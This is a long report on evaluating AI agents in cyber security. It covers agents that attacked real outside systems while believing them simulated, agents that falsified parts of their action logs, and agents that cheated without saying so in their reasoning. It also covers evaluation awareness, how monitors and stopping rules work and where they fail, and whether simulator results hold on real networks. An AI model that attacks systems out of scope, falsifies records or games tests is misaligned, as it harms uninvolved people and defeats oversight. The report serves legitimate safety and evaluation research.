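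Agents in the 2026 tests had no equivalent. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic recommends that escape tests instruct the agent to stop and report, which gives it an approved way to end the exercise.

People alone could not supervise agents as closely as a control team supervises human players. Suppose an evaluator runs 5,000 simulations of 300 actions each in three days, roughly the scale at which Irregular works. A control team would have to judge about six actions a second, day and night. Software therefore has to do most of the watching, with people making the decisions it refers to them.

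The monitoring software has to recognise an out-of-scope action among thousands of permitted attacks. Irregular says its incidents usually happened hundreds of turns into a run, so reading only the beginning of each record would have missed most of them. If one run in 10,000 goes out of scope, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the runs that stay in scope will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Anthropic asks testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, so it can distinguish an attack on the range from an attack on somebody else.

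Monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning can be misled. When Anthropic tested several monitors on its first three incidents, the new ones that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. But one that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. The record of an agent's actions may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues examined records from the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of them, so that a recorded command was not the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors.

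OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff could not have let the run of 27 June continue merely because stopping it seemed unnecessary. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. It believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, although its developers now know what to look for.

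An hour's delay would have mattered less at Hugging Face than in the PyPI incident. The agents at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. On PyPI, 15 systems ran the malicious package in the hour or so before it was removed. When an action can do harm that quickly, a monitor has to intervene before it takes effect. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal cyber tests does this for suspected escape attempts, then ends the task and alerts a person. AISI said in August that it was introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.

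Stopping runs affects the measured success rate as well as the risk. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed and a monitor ends 10 of the others. The success rate is 30% if evaluators count the stopped runs as failures and 33% if they leave them out. It could have been as high as 40% if the monitor had let all 10 continue and they had succeeded legitimately. A monitor that often stops permitted attacks would make an agent look less capable than it is, so readers need to know how many runs it ended and why.

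### What developers require of outside testers

Anthropic now requires every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow its practices. Besides checking the sandbox and stating the scope, testers must confirm that each challenge is solvable and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. The requirement does not apply to ordinary customers, whose models still have their safeguards.

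Testers can still ask for internet access. Anthropic will then work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. This requires good supervision before the more realistic test can run, but it also gives Anthropic a say in how outside testers evaluate its model.

OpenAI announced in August that it would review similar matters with its own testers, including how they agree on scope, handle credentials, monitor runs, report incidents and decide when to stop. Irregular had notified OpenAI on 29 July and AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI's alert.

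To prevent further misunderstandings, Irregular plans to document the setup and assumptions of each test with its customers. It is also expanding its manual review of runs and has created a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance on how to share records after an incident, so that negotiating access doesn't delay an investigation.

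## Checking whether the agent behaves as it would outside

Even a sealed and closely watched test can mislead evaluators if the agent behaves differently in it than in real use. An agent may recognise the test and change its behaviour, so the evaluators' predictions about real use become unreliable. It may also mistake real systems for part of a test, which can harm people uninvolved in the test. Researchers call an agent's belief that it is in a test, whether right or wrong, evaluation awareness.

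### Malware that stayed quiet in the laboratory

Malware researchers met this problem long before AI evaluators did. They run suspicious programs in sandboxes and record what the programs do. As Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti explained in 2011, malware can defeat this method by detecting the sandbox and doing nothing malicious there, so that it looks harmless to the analyst.

At first, malware mostly looked for signs of a virtual machine. Sandbox operators responded by hiding those signs or by switching to physical computers, which are harder to run in large numbers. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) showed that malware can still recognize a sandbox because it is too clean. Operators restore it to almost pristine condition after each analysis, whereas a computer in daily use accumulates browsing history, error records and temporary files. The researchers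 compared such traces on 270 people's computers with those in sandboxes from 16 vendors, and a simple set of rules could tell the two apart with 92.86% accuracy. Adding a few plausible files would not fix this, because many of the traces build up with age, and a supposedly three-year-old computer with one week of records still looks wrong.

Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran more than 180,000 malware samples and found that the share using at least one evasion technique rose from about 30% in 2016 to over 40% in 2020. But checks for virtual machines became rarer, probably because companies had moved their servers onto virtual machines and malware that avoided them would have missed those targets. They also found that harmless programs often make four of the checks that analysts associate with evasion. So a program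 that examines its surroundings is not necessarily hiding something, and neither is an agent that wonders whether a website is real.

Sandboxes have to change as ordinary computers change. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) compares seven sandbox platforms with three reference computers that have AI tools installed.

Analysts can catch evasive malware by running it in several environments and comparing what it does. AI evaluators now do something similar with agents, but it is harder because a language model's ability to recognise tests comes from its training, whereas malware uses a check that somebody wrote and an analyst may find in the code. Mistaking a real system for a test also has different consequences. Malware then does nothing, but an agent ordered to attack may go ahead because it thinks its target is fake.

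### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was an early study of whether language models can tell evaluations from real use. It found that leading models could do so better than chance, according to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026).

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Searching written reasoning gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

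Researchers can also ask a model to tell a real session from a simulated one, as Williams and colleagues did. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) consider the result closer to an upper bound on how often the model notices the difference unprompted. A model that can spot the difference when asked may not have been thinking about it while working.

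A third method looks at the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of six publicly downloadable models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the probe rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' activity contains information that helps distinguish tests from ordinary use, but not that the models act on it. Anthropic used its own tools to examine Claude Mythos Preview, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it.

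Anthropic found that internal signs of awareness seem to have shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how the behaviour changed. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

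*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an experiment to find out whether the evaluation software or the task makes an agent suspect it is being tested. AISI took tasks from records of its own staff using a coding agent and ran them in its evaluation software. It also ran scenarios there that gave the agent an opportunity for sabotage. If the agent becomes suspicious during the staff's ordinary tasks, something about the software is at fault, and evaluators can try to fix it. If only the sabotage scenarios make it suspicious, the cause is probably the task, and the suspicion may be unavoidable because developers rarely give agents such high-stakes work today.

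### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which altering models' internal representation of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another experiment, adding or removing written remarks about a test had little or no effect on the answers of publicly downloadable models.

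An agent's beliefs about what a test measures may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might push past a warning that it would otherwise obey.

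A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence revealed both that this was a test and what the test was about, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. It also covered only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

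Capability tests can also give distorted results when the model recognises them. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Making simulations more convincing

Evaluators can try to remove whatever gives a simulation away. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. Some noticed placeholder names, or two readings with the same timestamp. One opened files outside its workspace and found the planned attack labelled as test material. After the researchers fixed these flaws, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports across 672 runs, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three. The researchers caution that the fixes may have changed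 only what the agents wrote, and they cannot guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates everything the tested model interacts with. They had the auditor draft several versions of each message or tool response. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic one. The researchers then showed the tested model both the finished audit and real use, and checked how often it mistook the audit for real use.

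| Tested model | Ordinary audit taken for real | Improved audit taken for real | Concerning behaviour in the improved audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Guessing would give about 50%, so even the improved versions were easy to spot. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the tested model inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, so that it had the same instructions and tools as in ordinary use. This raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

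The changes in behaviour are hard to interpret because they could come from the different scenarios in the improved audits as well as from lower evaluation awareness. The new scenarios were longer and less blunt. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it could not reach anyone responsible. The improved audits did not create that situation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work.

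Starting from a real session avoids some of this invention. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue real sessions, and checks whether the continuation looks less realistic than the session it came from. Ten of the 30 real sessions used for comparison also contain misbehaviour, so that a judge can't identify the audit by misbehaviour alone.

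AISI made similar improvements to a test of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulator had made mistakes with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. The researchers gave it tools to calculate hashes and let it go back and correct errors that the agent noticed. But better simulation cannot remove all of the agent's suspicions, because GPT-6 Astra also reported errors that did not exist. It once dismissed a hash as fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, when the hash did have 64.

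Järviniemi and colleagues later ran eight models through 100 scenarios of this type.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
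| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The researchers distinguish two beliefs that could bias these results in opposite directions. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no harm, so the test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's result may be too high for this reason. An agent that thinks evaluators are checking its conduct may hold back, which could make the newer Anthropic models look better behaved than they are. Those models suspected a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot say with confidence that the newer models are better behaved.

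### Re-running Anthropic's incidents

The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents attacked real systems that they mostly described as part of an exercise. On 30 July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation because, according to the prompt, they had no internet access. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic now tested whether those beliefs explained the models' actions.

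The researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, changed some of what the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model made up the replies to the tested model's commands, so those commands could not affect real systems. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was fake, signs that the target was real should have stopped it.

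| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | It acknowledged this possibility in 88% of re-runs instead of 11%, but still took the action in about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the malicious package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
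| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictional | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% of unaltered re-runs |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It always backed off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a long-established business | It acted on the company's systems in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
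| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's message prohibiting access | The rate fell to zero |

Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when it saw the evidence without the rest of the transcript. Separate copies of the model judged 79% of the original tool outputs to be signs of a real system, but its reasoning during the incident clearly treated only about 1% that way. When researchers questioned it partway through the transcript, it sometimes admitted a small chance of causing real harm. When they then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

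The research model had tried harder to find out where it was, using about 50,000 tokens before concluding that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised a real company and stopped. Anthropic had presented this in July as an encouraging sign, but the re-runs suggest that it was partly luck, since the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers gave it a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, however, it always abandoned the task soon after losing its original target.

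When asked at various points in its attack, Opus 4.7 said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It knew the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission, which explains why the business record made no difference and the notice did.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. This is a stronger claim than that a false prompt misled them. One weakness of the method is that each re-run began with a long record of the model already pursuing its plan, and a model may continue a plan that it would not have started. Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activity, but considers those results inconclusive.

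AISI's study of its own incident supports the conclusion about Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 in the reconstruction where it kept attacking despite added information that the maintainer was real. After they had added about four pieces of information, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked after giving such answers. When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was fake, it often pointed to a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers have such a file.

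An agent can reasonably believe that a target is probably fake and still be wrong to attack it. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 tests described as offline really are offline, and an agent sees evidence that is 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. The probability that it is on the real internet rises from 0.1% to about 9%. A simulation is still much more likely, but few people would accept a 9% chance of attacking an uninvolved company to finish an exercise.

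### What the simulated replication can show

Anthropic also built simulations of the incidents, which a model could play from the beginning. One was the capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, which is now part of Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. The rates of severely harmful runs were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

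Mythos 5, like the newer models, did severe harm only in runs where it had described something about the situation as fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided the people were bots or actors.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution besides the environment being simulated. The auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates of such behaviour are probably higher than in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear permissions. A language model also writes the messages that supposedly come from people, which may reveal to the agent that the environment is simulated.

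Such rates depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's runs but did something severely harmful in 33% of Anthropic's. For Opus 5, the rates were 1% and 31%. The gap is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and the scenarios also differed. Mythos 5 was the worst by a wide margin in both tests, so that comparison is more reliable than any of the percentages.

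The results also varied between Anthropic's own scenarios. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the company, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

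### Whether more realism would solve the problem

An agent that cannot tell a test from reality should behave the same way in both, which is a good argument for more realistic tests. The history of malware supports this argument, since once virtual machines had become normal targets, malware checked for them less often. But an agent could also behave the same way in both because it treats reality as another test.

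More realistic tests may make that mistake more likely. In the example above, the agent's evidence was 100 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. If designers copied every website and security certificate so well that the evidence was equally likely in both, the probability would stay at 0.1%. Mythos 5 sometimes went further and treated realism as evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded it arguing that matching dates on independent websites were typical of a high-quality simulation.

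Training may add to the problem. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. They were, but the model could make the same excuse in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal use.

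In Anthropic's re-runs, signs of realism did little to stop Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7, but explicit statements about the target or permission worked much better. Evaluators can therefore keep the environment convincing and make its limits unmistakable. They can also give the agent a permitted way to give up, which barely reduces realism because employees can usually report that a task is impossible. To learn what the agent would do without clear limits, they can run the same sealed scenario with and without those limits and report both rates.

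Realism would matter less if agents behaved well whatever they believed about their surroundings. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which cheema quotes, calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Evaluators can test whether an agent does this even in an unconvincing simulation, but they have to look at what it does rather than what it writes. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra often wrote that it should treat its surroundings as real but sometimes attacked anyway.

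## Checking results against the world outside

A result transfers if it holds outside the test environment, and checking this requires measuring what happens outside and comparing. Few teams that test AI agents have done this. Researchers in neighbouring fields have made such comparisons for more than 20 years, and their studies often identify the feature that made a result hold or fail. In many of these studies, though, the more realistic setting is also a copy, as when a simulator is compared with a network of virtual machines.

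### Traffic that gave the attacks away

The simulated air force base described earlier was part of a comparison of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the comparison in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, which had funded the systems and wanted to know which worked best. Other researchers then used the recorded traffic as a standard benchmark. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the laboratory had published little about how it validated its data. Without that information, nobody could tell whether a program that raised few false alarms on the artificial traffic would also raise few on a real network.

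Mahoney and Chan showed in 2003 that the concern was justified, because the values of one packet counter revealed attacks. When they mixed real traffic into the simulated traffic, the detectors caught fewer attacks. Real traffic contains a much wider variety of values, so a quirk of the simulation no longer stands out, and a detector has to rely on features that would also distinguish an attack on a working network.

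Researchers can use this method without knowing which quirks the simulation has. But it corrects only the background, because the attacks in the mixture still came from the laboratory.

### Attacks that were missing from the training data

Detectors for industrial equipment can fail for a different reason, which is that a real intruder may try a kind of attack they weren't trained on. Many of them learn from recorded traffic that includes labelled attacks, and their developers have reported detection rates above 99%. The developers usually split a recording at random, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest, so the same kinds of attack appear in both parts and the test doesn't show whether the detector would catch a new kind.

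*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) measured how well three published detectors catch kinds of attack they weren't trained on. The data consisted of 274,628 packets from a gas pipeline system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which came in 35 types and seven categories. The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data, retrained each detector, and checked how much of the missing category it still caught.

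One of the detectors, a neural network, caught 90.3% of the malicious commands that change the equipment's state if it had been trained on such commands, but only 6.3% if it had not. Leaving an attack out of training barely changed the share of alarms that were correct, so operators who judged a detector by its false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

The detectors recognised some attacks they hadn't trained on. Two of the three caught nearly all the attacks in one new category. Within another category, they recognised unfamiliar attacks with absurd pressure readings, but did much worse on one whose false readings stayed mostly within the normal range. The detectors that were most accurate on familiar attacks tended to be worse at spotting the categories that were hardest to recognise without training on them.

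The experiment used the same pipeline throughout, so it doesn't show how the detectors would perform in another plant. It also covers only three detectors. Kus and colleagues asked the developers of four others for their code but did not get it. They then rebuilt those four and could not reproduce the published results.

These findings matter for tests of AI agents because a range may include such a detector as its defence. If the agent uses attacks the detector was trained on, it will be caught and score low. The same agent might go unnoticed in a real plant by trying an attack the detector has never seen.

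### Moving agents out of the simulator

Researchers who build automated defenders usually train them in a simulator and hope to use them on a real network. Most of these defenders are smaller programs, not language models, and they learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions, receiving a score and adjusting. This can take millions of steps, which is impractical on real machines because they respond too slowly.

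*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 25 specialists, divides the resulting problem into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The second comes from how the designers present the network to the agent, which covers what it can see and do, how its turns relate to continuous events, and what earns it a reward. For example, a simulator might tell the defender whether each machine shows signs of a break-in with a single yes or no, while a real network produces a stream of log entries that somebody has to interpret first. An agent can therefore fail on a real network that the simulator copied well, because the information it learned from isn't available there.

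In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) isolated one of these features, the format of the logs. They wrote the events of one imaginary ransomware attack in three formats that security products use. Two simple programs then had to detect the attack's five stages and identify the process and machine responsible for each. Both programs detected all five stages in every format. The third format stores a process and its network connections in separate rows, and in that format one program identified the responsible process for only three stages. The other program matched up the rows and identified it for all five. An evaluator who measured only detection would have concluded that both programs transferred perfectly between formats, but in a real incident the first program might have shut down the wrong process or left the malicious one running.

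Much of the research on automated defence uses CybORG, a simulator that comes with an emulator so that agents can in principle move between the two. Its developers used the emulator to confirm that actions have the same effects in both, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). That is good evidence about the actions CybORG includes, but *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that human defenders have many options that CybORG does not offer.

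Simulator scores can also be unreliable before anyone tries to transfer them. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a public competition built on CybORG and identifies six defects in the competition's software and in one of the defenders entered in it. For example, if a defender gives an order while it is still busy with the previous one, the simulator silently drops the new order. The competition's scoring script also does not control the defender's own random choices, which accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in outcome between episodes for the defender examined. If a researcher ran that defender once in the simulator and once on a network, the scores might differ for reasons unrelated to the network.

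Attack agents have the same difficulty moving between environments. *NASimEmu* (2023) trained an attacker in a simulator, ran it on an emulated copy of the network, and reports that it performed credibly. In two places the emulated network behaved differently from the simulator and an action failed, but the action worked when the agent repeated it. The agent always makes the same choice when nothing it can see has changed, so it would have been stuck if the action had kept failing. The experiment was a demonstration and provides no success rate to compare with the simulator's.

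*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) does provide such rates, for an attacker trained in one simulator and then used in another without further training. The two simulators describe networks differently, so the researchers added rules to translate between them. One version also had a learned component that made situations in the two simulators look alike to the attacker.

| Version of the attacker | Wins where it trained | Wins in the second simulator |
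|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translation rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translation rules and learned component | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The second version scores far higher than the third in the first simulator, but almost the same in the second. Its higher score came largely from habits that helped only in the first simulator, so it was a poor basis for choosing between the two versions.

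The ranking was reversed in a third simulator, which differed more from the original. With the rules alone, the attacker did nothing and so won none of its 20 attempts, while with the learned component it won all 20. An agent's total failure in a new environment may therefore mean only that it could not make sense of what it saw there.

Saika and colleagues also checked the attacker's behaviour on emulated machines and found it similar to that of attackers trained for that environment. They leave the full emulation results to later work. The similarity is encouraging, but it does not show that the attacks succeed equally often.

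Some researchers skip the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender that trains directly on a network of real software with imitation users. To save time, the defender does most of its practice in a model it builds from its observations. The paper calls the network an "operational network", but the researchers emulated it in a cloud system. Readers may need to check what "operational" or "real-world" refers to in a study's title or summary.

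### A simulator-trained defender on 37 machines

The Swedish study *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested defenders on a much larger scale and recorded what went wrong. Its defenders trained for two million steps in a simulator, then ran on a cyber range with 37 virtual machines. An automatic attack program had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. The defender could shut a machine down, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait.

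The score was a running penalty, so lower was better. It rose for every machine the attacker controlled and for every machine the defender had disabled, since a company can't use a machine that is switched off. In some runs the attacker took a direct route to its goal, and in others it explored. Some runs included simulated employees who exchanged emails and opened files.

| Defender | Direct attacker, no employees | Direct attacker, employees | Exploring attacker, no employees | Exploring attacker, employees |
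|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Trained with false and missed alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

Ordinary office activity hurt the defenders' results most. The employees roughly doubled the rate of false alerts, and the defenders responded by disabling machines that nobody had attacked. This more than doubled the penalty for the defender trained with perfect alerts when it faced the direct attacker. A test without employees would have made all three automatic defenders look much better than they were.

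Training with imperfect alerts helped one defender. Its simulator made 1% of the alerts false and left out another 1%, and it learned to be more cautious and did better than the other automatic defenders in all four conditions. The simulator did not need to reproduce the employees for this to work, and its error rate was lower than the false-alert rate the researchers measured on the range.

Even this defender did worse against the direct attacker than having no defender. It did better on average against the exploring attacker, but chance could explain that advantage because its results varied widely and each condition had only about eight runs. The people did far better than this defender against both attackers, though only five took part.

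The simulator had predicted part of this. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports that the simple rule worked best there when alerts were perfect, but a trained defender did better when they were not. The trained defender also did better on the range, where alerts were far from perfect. In the simulator, the defenders did much worse when the researchers trained the attacker as well, which was not tested on the range. The attack program on the range followed more predictable methods, so the range results may overstate how well these defenders would cope with a capable AI agent.

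Several faults came from assumptions built into the simulator. A defender's order always takes effect in the simulator, but some orders got lost on the range. At first the simulated employees could switch on their own machines, which undid the defender's work. The first version of the command for cutting off a machine also blocked its alerts, so the defender couldn't see what happened on that machine. Due to an oversight, the attacker's starting point had no monitoring software for the whole study, so the defender could never remove the attacker completely.

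Another fault made the attack program malfunction for several rounds, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping the attack. They discovered the mistake only when they ran the network without a defender and the attack still failed. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attack program worked.

### Work that passes a test and work that people accept

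Comparisons for coding agents can be more precise, because researchers can have the same piece of work judged by both automatic tests and human maintainers. Many coding benchmarks ask the agent to fix a problem from a real open-source project, then use automatic tests to check the fix. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, apply broader standards, such as whether others will be able to read and update the code.

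METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined one solution for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes on average to finish each one. METR excluded several other runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

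METR (2026) followed this with a larger study, in which four maintainers decided whether to accept code without knowing if a person or a model had written it. They reviewed 296 solutions by five models to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of those.

That last figure shows how much of the disagreement comes from the reviewers. If maintainers would turn down a third of the work that their own projects once accepted, a model cannot be expected to reach 100%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. The models scored about 35 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half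 of the solutions that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written, which is less serious, and METR expects better instructions could prevent much of it. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. The newest models in the study date from autumn 2025, so today's models might do considerably better. METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

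Automatic tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR looked for this and found it in one of 27 problems. So the errors in this benchmark mostly made the agents look better than they were.

A captured flag in a cyber range has a similar limitation to a passed test. It proves that the agent reached the flag, which is enough to test whether it can break in. It doesn't show what else a real attacker or a paying client would care about, such as whether anyone noticed the intrusion.

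In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and concluded that earlier results had been too optimistic. They attributed the difference to shortcomings in the older benchmarks. Because their tasks were also new, the comparison cannot separate the effect of live websites from that of different tasks. It also gets harder to repeat as the websites change.

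### AI agents on a live university network

In late 2025, a Stanford-led team gave ten cybersecurity professionals and several AI agents permission to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines and which thousands of people depend on (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). Each participant had an ordinary student-level account. The researchers compared about ten hours of the professionals' work with the same amount from their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs others that work in parallel.

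Points depended on how serious each weakness was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11 reports. Most of the other agents did worse than nearly all of the professionals. Two agents refused the task, and another got stuck while surveying the network.

Three of the systems also have scores on the Cybench challenges, so readers can compare their results across the two settings.

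| System | Cybench success rate | Points on the live network | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

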